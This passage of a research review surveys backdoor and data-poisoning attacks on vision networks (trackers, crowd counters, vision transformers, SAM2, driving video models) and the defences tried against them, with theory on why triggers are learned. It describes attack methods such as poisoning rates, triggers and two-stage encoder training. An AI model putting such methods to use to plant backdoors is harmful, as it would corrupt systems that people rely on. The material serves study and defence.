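The attack changes the features of the whole backbone, so there may be no small set of neurons to remove, which would explain why these repairs failed. This change could also make the attack detectable. In all three trackers that Li and colleagues attacked, triggered frames formed a cluster well away from clean ones on a plot of the backbone's features. A defender could watch for frames with abnormal features during tracking, without needing a target class or the training data. The researchers did not test this and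 left methods that only detect a backdoor for later work.

The poison-only attack by Huang and colleagues also survived colour changes and fine-tuning. Its victim has the training data, but the poison is spread over background regions that already differ enormously from one another. It would be harder to filter out there than in a class of similar images.

### Crowd counters output a map

Sun and colleagues tried three defences on a CSRNet model with a backdoor meant to reduce counts to 20% when the image contained rain. They poisoned 10% of the training images in ShanghaiTech A.

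The first two were pruning and fine-pruning, which they continued until they had removed 90% of the neurons in the selected layers. Counts on rainy images went back up to 0.95 times the true count, which looks like a cure. But the mean error rose from 92 to 416 people, on a dataset with about 500 people per image, and counts on clean images rose to 1.83 times the truth. (The paper prints the symbol for rainy images next to both ratios, but the second must refer to clean ones, because it started near 1.)

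The two ratios together suggest that the backdoor survived pruning. Rain cut the pruned network's count from 1.83 to 0.95 times the true count, a fall of nearly half, while it cuts a clean CSRNet's count on this dataset by about a quarter. Pruning seems to have weakened the backdoor and inflated every count, and on rainy images this inflation happened to offset the backdoor's remaining effect. Errors can cancel like this whenever the output is a quantity, so a correct count on a triggered image doesn't show that the network has recovered in that case, as a correct label would for a classifier.

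Fine-pruning would not normally go this far, since the defender is supposed to stop when performance on clean data drops below a limit. A defender who followed that rule would have ended up with a more accurate crowd-counting model that retained more of its backdoor.

The third defence was adversarial neuron pruning, with the error of the density map in place of the classification loss. After 2,000 rounds, the count on rainy images was 0.25 times the truth, compared with 0.21 without the defence, and performance on clean images was much worse. (The main results in the same paper give 0.29 for an undefended network with these settings, so the small improvement may be no more than variation between training runs.)

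Sun and colleagues conclude that the backdoor shares its neurons with normal counting. This fits the attack, which makes the network give each head less density than usual. That requires the neurons that find heads, and they are active on every clean image. The assumption behind adversarial neuron pruning is also doubtful for density maps. In a classifier, damaged weights push errors towards one target class, which helps to reveal the backdoor. In a counting network, the damage can raise or lower the density anywhere, and many of the neurons most sensitive to it may be the ones that do the counting.

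Reconstructing the trigger is also harder. The defender would have to guess which of countless possible maps the attacker wanted the network to output, and penalising large masks would steer the search away from a trigger like rain that covers the whole image. Du and colleagues adapted trigger reconstruction to networks that output numbers, but they tested it on gaze and head-pose networks with only two or three outputs.

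A simple check of the annotations may be more promising for this attack. A defender could run a counter trained on another dataset over the suspect images and inspect those where its count differs greatly from the number of marked heads. An image with 80% of its heads deleted should be near the top of that list, but a 20% change could be too small to distinguish from the counter's ordinary errors.

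## Why networks learn triggers, and how general this is

Attackers have planted backdoors in classifiers, detectors, trackers and crowd counters, with triggers as different as a single bright pixel and a picture of rain. Most explanations of why this works start from the idea that a trigger is easier to learn than the objects in the images, and that a network can learn it without getting worse at its ordinary task.

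### Networks usually learn the trigger early

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, compared how fast a convolutional network learns clean and poisoned examples. They ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10, poisoned 10% of the training set each time, and tracked the average loss on both kinds of example over the epochs (passes through the training set). In all nine, the loss fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones in the first few epochs, and in six it was almost zero after two. The network learned the poisoned examples faster when the attack was more successful and when more of the data was poisoned.

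Their explanation is that an ordinary dataset contains many difficult images, while a trigger gives the network one simple rule that fits every poisoned example. The high poisoning rate must also have helped. At 10%, 5,000 images carry both the trigger and the target label, as many as a whole CIFAR-10 class contains. The result is therefore weaker evidence about attacks that use only 25 or 75 poisoned images.

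Li and colleagues also built a defence on the difference in speed, which tests the idea more directly. Simply deleting the examples with the lowest loss did not work. Some poisoned examples still had a high loss, some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, and after about 20 epochs many clean examples have a low loss too. So for the first 20 of 100 epochs, they replaced the loss L of each example with

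sign(L − γ) · L, with γ = 0.5

Whenever an example's loss falls below 0.5, the sign flips, so training pushes the loss back up. This holds clean examples near 0.5, but the loss on poisoned examples drops so quickly that many still end up lower. The defender then selects the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the remaining epochs, the defender trains the network to raise its loss on those examples and lower it on all the others.

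Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than without it. Even with half the training set poisoned, it reduced the success rate of a patch attack from 100% to 5%. The defence could hardly work this well if the isolated 1% were mostly clean images.

However, a backdoor can be reliable even if the network doesn't learn it first. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a broad comparison of attacks and defences, also found that the loss usually falls faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, but that this isn't always true for BadNets patches. In the exceptions, the training loss was no lower on poisoned images than on clean ones, yet the trigger worked on test images far more often than the network classified clean test images correctly.

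### Room for a second rule

An easily learned trigger helps the attacker only if the network can respond to it without losing accuracy on clean images. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when this is possible. They consider binary classification, with a true classifier h* that labels every input correctly and a learner that picks a classifier from a family H containing h*.

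The memorisation capacity of H on top of h* is the largest number k of separate, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k that the learner can label at will. More exactly, for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, the family must contain a classifier ĥ that meets two conditions:

- ĥ(x) = b_i for every x in X_i
- ĥ(x) = h*(x) with probability 1 when x comes from the clean data

For a backdoor, the relevant sets are those an attacker can produce by adding an allowed trigger to inputs of the non-target class. Manoj and Blum prove that if the capacity for such sets is at least 1, the attacker can plant a backdoor, and if it is 0, no attack can succeed by their definition. The sufficient number of poisoned examples depends on how complex H is and how reliable the trigger has to be, but not on the number of clean examples, so the poisoning rate can be arbitrarily low in a large enough dataset.

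In a small invented example, each image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂. In clean images, x₁ lies between −1 and 1, x₂ is always 0, and the class is "positive" when x₁ is above 0. The learner uses a linear classifier, the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The attacker takes negative images, sets x₂ to 1 and labels them positive. The classifier x₁ + 2x₂ fits both the clean and the poisoned data. It equals x₁ on clean images and is at least −1 + 2 = 1 on triggered images, so it classifies all triggered images as positive. The classifier x₁ would give the triggered images their true label. The learner can therefore give the triggered images either label without any errors on clean data, so the capacity is at least 1.

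Now suppose x₂ varies between −1 and 1 in clean images and is unrelated to the class. Any weight on x₂ would then make the classifier misclassify some clean images near the boundary, so the capacity is 0 and the attack is impossible.

The corner pixel in the BadNets attack on handwritten digits resembles x₂ in the first case, because it is dark in every clean image. This also explains how a patch could work so well on logistic regression, despite its few weights. A small model can have spare capacity if the task leaves some inputs unused. Manoj and Blum show that a linear classifier has a spare capacity of at least d − s when its clean data fill only s of d dimensions. With enough unused dimensions, even a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker does not need to know what the clean data look like.

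More varied data would not protect every model. Manoj and Blum also consider classifiers that label points on a line and may switch between two classes up to d times, when the true rule switches only s times. Even if clean data cover the whole line, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because the learner can use two extra switches to memorise each isolated point.

The theorem covers mislabelled poison and a learner that fits its training set perfectly. It is little help in estimating how many poisoned images are needed to backdoor a deep network, because the number its guarantee requires grows with the VC dimension, a measure of model complexity. For a network with millions of weights, that number would typically exceed the number of images in most datasets. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions,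 that one poisoned example can be enough.

### A theory for convolutional networks

Manoj and Blum's result concerns which classifiers exist, not how training produces them. *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) studies the training process in a simplified network.

The data model treats an image as P separate patches, each a list of numbers. One patch contains one of K equally common features, such as a wheel or a headlight, and the feature's sign gives the class. The other patches contain random noise. The attacker takes n_po of the n training images, all from the non-target class, replaces a noise patch in each with a fixed trigger v, and relabels them as the target class.

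The network has C filters w_c and applies each one to every patch:

F(x) = Σ φ(w_c · x_p), summed over all filters c and patches p

The activation φ is cubic for small values and linear for large ones. Only the filters learn, by gradient descent from small random weights. Because of the cubic part, a filter that already responds slightly to a pattern adapts to it faster. If the trigger is unrelated to the features and the noise is ignored, the times needed to learn a feature u and the trigger v are roughly

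T_u = nK / ((n − n_po) · σ₀ · ‖u‖³) and T_v = n / (n_po · σ₀ · ‖v‖³)

where σ₀ is the scale of the initial weights and ‖·‖ is the strength of a pattern. The network learns the trigger first if (‖v‖/‖u‖)³ is much larger than n/(n_po · K).

With 1% of the images poisoned and 20 features, n/(n_po · K) is 100/20 = 5, so the trigger has to be well over 1.7 times as strong as a feature. With 100 features, the threshold is 1. This makes the idea of an "easy" trigger more precise. The trigger appears in every poisoned image, while each natural feature appears in only some of the images, so the trigger's rarity matters less as the number of natural features grows.

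The analysis also supports the explanation that wrong labels help the attack because training keeps strengthening the response to the trigger until it outweighs the feature of the true class. But the attacker can't poison too much of the data, because the wrong labels also interfere with learning the features.

Li and Liu report that experiments on two real datasets agree with their theory, but their model leaves out much of what earlier attacks depended on. It has two classes and two layers, its second layer is fixed, and its trigger replaces a patch of background. It doesn't cover faint patterns across the whole image, warping or clean-label attacks. The trigger's position has no effect in the model because the network adds up the responses from all the patches, whereas Truong and colleagues found that position matters in real classifiers when they moved a square around at random.

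### How strong a rare trigger has to be

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate how much stronger a trigger must become as poisoned examples become rarer. They study a single neuron,

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

and an attacker who adds a pattern of strength α to a share π of one class and changes the labels. They compare a linear model, in which β is always 0, with one that learns a feature, in which β can change and u points towards the trigger.

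In the linear model, poisoning tilts w towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered test image is shifted by α in the same direction, so its score changes by an amount proportional to πα². In the other model, poisoning also switches on the squared term, with β proportional to πα². The term then multiplies this by the square of the trigger's strength, which adds a change proportional to πα⁴. To keep the same success rate as π shrinks, the attacker needs

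- α proportional to π^(−1/2) in the linear model
- α proportional to π^(−1/4) in the model that learns a feature

An attacker with a hundredth as much poisoned data therefore needs a trigger 10 times as strong in the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong in the other model. Li and Liu's condition for learning the trigger first implies a factor of about 4.6, although a trigger may succeed without being learned first.

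With 1% of a class poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on MNIST with feature learning and 15% without it. Seddik and Seddik trained on random points from bell-shaped distributions fitted to the image datasets, not on the images themselves, so these experiments are less realistic than they sound. They also compared a neural network with frozen features to one whose features could change. At every poisoning rate, a weaker trigger was enough for the attack to work on the network whose features could change.

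They connect their result with a finding that language models need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, however large the training set. Under their formula, however, the trigger has to be twice as strong if the same number of poisoned examples is in a dataset 16 times as large. Making a trigger stronger may not always help the attack. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses regularised linear classifiers with limited training data and finds effects that the usual theory for unlimited data does not capture. These effects also appear in ResNet-18, a deep convolutional network.

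### Is a trigger different from any other feature?

If networks learn triggers in the same way as natural features, a defender may be unable to tell the two apart. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that telling them apart is impossible in general without assumptions about the data or the attack.

Suppose 500 training images labelled "ship" have a white square in the corner. An attacker may have put it there, or the images may come from a port whose cameras print a square on every picture. If the files are identical in both cases, a program that checks only the files must give the same answer for both, so it will either miss the attack or raise a false alarm. Looking for wrong labels doesn't solve the problem, because honest datasets also contain mistakes and the program can learn what a ship looks like only from the same data. Public datasets also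 contain ordinary objects, such as jeans, that can act as triggers even though no attacker put them there.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no filter can find every backdoor from the training data alone. If so, every defence depends on some assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Their own explicit assumption is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on examples that have it. Their detection method comes with a guarantee if this assumption holds.

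The assumption may not hold, because an attacker may settle for a weak trigger. Many clean-label attacks work only about half the time, and a camera's watermark could easily be a stronger feature than their triggers.

The impossibility argument is harder to dispute, but it applies only to a defender who has nothing but the data. Real defenders may know who supplied each image, have a trusted dataset, or be able to ask people whether a sticker turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign. Manoj and Blum show formally how such knowledge helps. If defenders know which changes to an image should never affect its label, they can train the network to resist the worst of those changes. With enough data, this either produces a classifier that resists the backdoor or fails in a way that reveals the poison. In their tests on MNIST, the training loss under such changes rose with the share of poisoned images.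 But defenders who list only small changes to pixels would not be protected against a trigger such as jeans.

The distinction may also matter less than it seems, because a classifier that labels any image containing a white square as a ship is a problem for its owner whether or not anyone intended that behavior.

### Vision transformers

None of these explanations depends on convolution. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer combines information across the tokens, and an extra token gathers the information used to choose a class. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) examines how such networks represent a trigger.

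They downloaded backdoored transformers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the images poisoned and relabeled. For their main results, they used 33 models on which the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. In each layer, they took the internal values for a triggered image, subtracted those for the same image without the trigger, and averaged the differences over many images. They call this average, r, the backdoor direction.

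Adding r to the tokens of clean images sent 93.7% of them to the target class on average. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct label for 53.8%, compared with 2.1% before. They then removed the direction from the weights permanently, replacing each relevant weight matrix W with

W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

where r̂ is a backdoor direction from one layer, scaled to length 1. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, and clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one attack that survived was the blended pattern on CIFAR-100. All the others dropped below 5%.

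Researchers have found that transformers also represent many ordinary concepts as single directions, so this is good evidence that the network stores a trigger much as it stores any other feature. Defenders can't use r to find a backdoor, because calculating it requires the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone, which worked well for warping and for a trigger that slightly reduces the number of colours, but not at all for patches.

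The 33 models can't show how often attacks on transformers succeed, because the researchers selected models on which the attack had worked. They note that some attacks with 1% poisoning reached success rates of only 40% to 70%, and that attacks with lower poisoning rates generally failed. They also left out a low-frequency trigger whose success rate never exceeded 5% on the available transformers. Convolutional classifiers have learned backdoors from much less poison, but the networks and training methods differ too much for a fair comparison.

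### A video model that older attacks did not fool

SAM2 is a transformer-based model that outlines an object throughout a video after a user marks it with a click, a box or an outline. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, tried four older image triggers on it. They poisoned 5% of the training data, pairing triggered frames with an empty outline so that the model would learn not to outline the marked object. They then used the same triggers in their own attack, in which the attacker controls the training. The table shows success rates on DAVIS, a set of 150 videos.

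| Trigger | Ordinary poisoning, click | Ordinary poisoning, box or outline | New attack, click | New attack, box | New attack, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3.5% | 0% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% |
| Blended | 3.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 94.1% | 66.1% |
| Warping | 3.5% | 0% | 85.5% | 87.0% | 43.6% |
| Frequency change | 4.0% | 0% | 64.9% | 52.2% | 26.3% |

A clean model returned an empty outline 2.1% of the time after a click, so ordinary poisoning achieved almost nothing by this measure.

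The new attack has two stages. The attacker first trains the image encoder to give every triggered frame the features of one fixed picture, while clean frames keep their usual features. They then train the decoder to return an empty outline for those features, wherever the user clicks. With the patch and a click, the first stage alone achieved 94.4% success and the second alone 3.9%, so the crucial step was evidently making the encoder separate triggered frames from clean ones.

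Zhang and colleagues think ordinary poisoning fails to do this because the user's mark keeps the model focused on the object. To check, they compared the encoder's gradients for clean frames and their triggered copies. With ordinary patch poisoning, the two gradients pointed in broadly opposite directions for only 4.8% of pairs, compared with 95.2% for the new attack. So ordinary poisoning mostly changed the encoder in similar ways for both frames. This is consistent with the failure but doesn't prove what caused it.

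The success measure may exaggerate the failure of ordinary patch poisoning, because it counts a frame only if the outline is completely empty. An attack that removed 90% of the object would score zero. Ordinary patch poisoning did change the model, whose quality score on clean videos with a click fell from 0.526 to 0.368. The new attack with the patch also lowered this score, to 0.377, and a victim could notice the drop.

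Shifted annotations had failed in a similar way on OSTrack, as had small patches on a crowd counter. In both cases, an attacker who chose a trigger to suit the task still succeeded with poisoned data alone. For attacks without control of training, Zhang and colleagues tested only standard image triggers, so SAM2 may also be vulnerable to a poison-only attack designed for it.

### Eye movements

The attack on eye-movement prediction by Romero and colleagues shows how much results can depend on the kind of trigger. Their 93.5% success rate with 2.5% of the training set poisoned came from combining a white patch with an invisible text character. The table gives results for each trigger separately, for the attack that makes a predicted search longer. The first dataset records people searching for objects, and the second people answering questions about pictures.

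| Training set poisoned | Object search, patch | Object search, text | Questions, patch | Questions, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 6.9% | 89.9% | 7.8% | 39.4% |
| 5% | 67.0% | 90.2% | 8.1% | 61.9% |
| 10% | 87.1% | 95.1% | 9.4% | 83.1% |

An attack succeeds here if the trigger lengthens the predicted search by more than a small margin, which Romero and colleagues set so that a clean model would exceed it about 5% of the time. By that standard, the patch had almost no effect at the lowest poisoning rate, or at any poisoning rate on the second dataset. The study therefore provides evidence of a backdoor with an image trigger on only one of the two datasets. Romero and colleagues suggest that a text character is a clearer signal for the model to learn than the patch.

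Their other attack sends the search to a knife instead of the requested object. Its success rate of up to 61% measures how much less often the model finds the requested object, not how often it reaches the knife. The attack worked about equally well on a second model, with a rate of 62%.

### Predicting the road ahead

*BadDreamer* attacked a model that predicts road video. The 28,130 training sequences each had four input frames and four frames to predict. The attack poisoned 5% of the sequences by adding the yellow delivery rider to the input frames only.

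The rider was missing from all four predicted frames in 92.5% of triggered tests, compared with 18.8% for a clean video model. The backdoor in the video model also affected a separate planner trained only on correct driving data. The planner chose to keep going when it should have slowed or stopped in 90.3% of triggered tests, compared with 17.5% with the clean video model. Both errors occurred together in 86.2% of triggered tests, compared with 12.5% with the clean model.

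As in the clean-label attack on trackers, the attacker does not have to falsify the correct answer, because the rider is already absent from the real recording. Correct labels seem to hinder an attacker much less when the goal is to make a model overlook something than when it is to make a classifier name the wrong class.

The backdoor was not very specific. A rider in blue disappeared 34.2% of the time and a yellow bicycle 39.9%, so other road users could activate it by accident. The evidence comes from one driving system and one trigger, and the paper does not give the number of triggered tests. Eight of the nine main percentages are consistent with a sample of 80 cases, which would be small for a claim about driving safety.

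### Two reasons for caution

Published results probably make backdoors look easier to plant than they are. An attack that works makes a more interesting paper, and researchers may never write up those that fail. Failures mostly appear as baselines in someone else's paper, like the four image triggers on SAM2. Those results may understate how well the older attacks work, since a new method looks better if the old ones do badly.

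*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) compared poisoning and backdoor attacks that researchers had originally tested under different conditions. It found that the attacks' success depended heavily on the experimental setup, and that existing methods might not work in realistic settings.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li and colleagues planted their backdoors without random flips and crops, because these weaken the attacks, and left some attacks out on two datasets because they could not reproduce them. Li and Liu's formula suggests one reason attacks are so sensitive to training choices. In the formula, the time needed to learn a trigger is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so if cropping or compression halved the strength, the network would need eight times as long.

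This sensitivity matters less to an attacker who controls the training, since they can adjust the attack until it works. An attacker who only supplies data has to choose the trigger and the number of poisoned images in advance, often without knowing how the victim will train. The high success rates in this literature are therefore better evidence of what a well-informed attacker could do than of what would happen if a stranger put poisoned images online.
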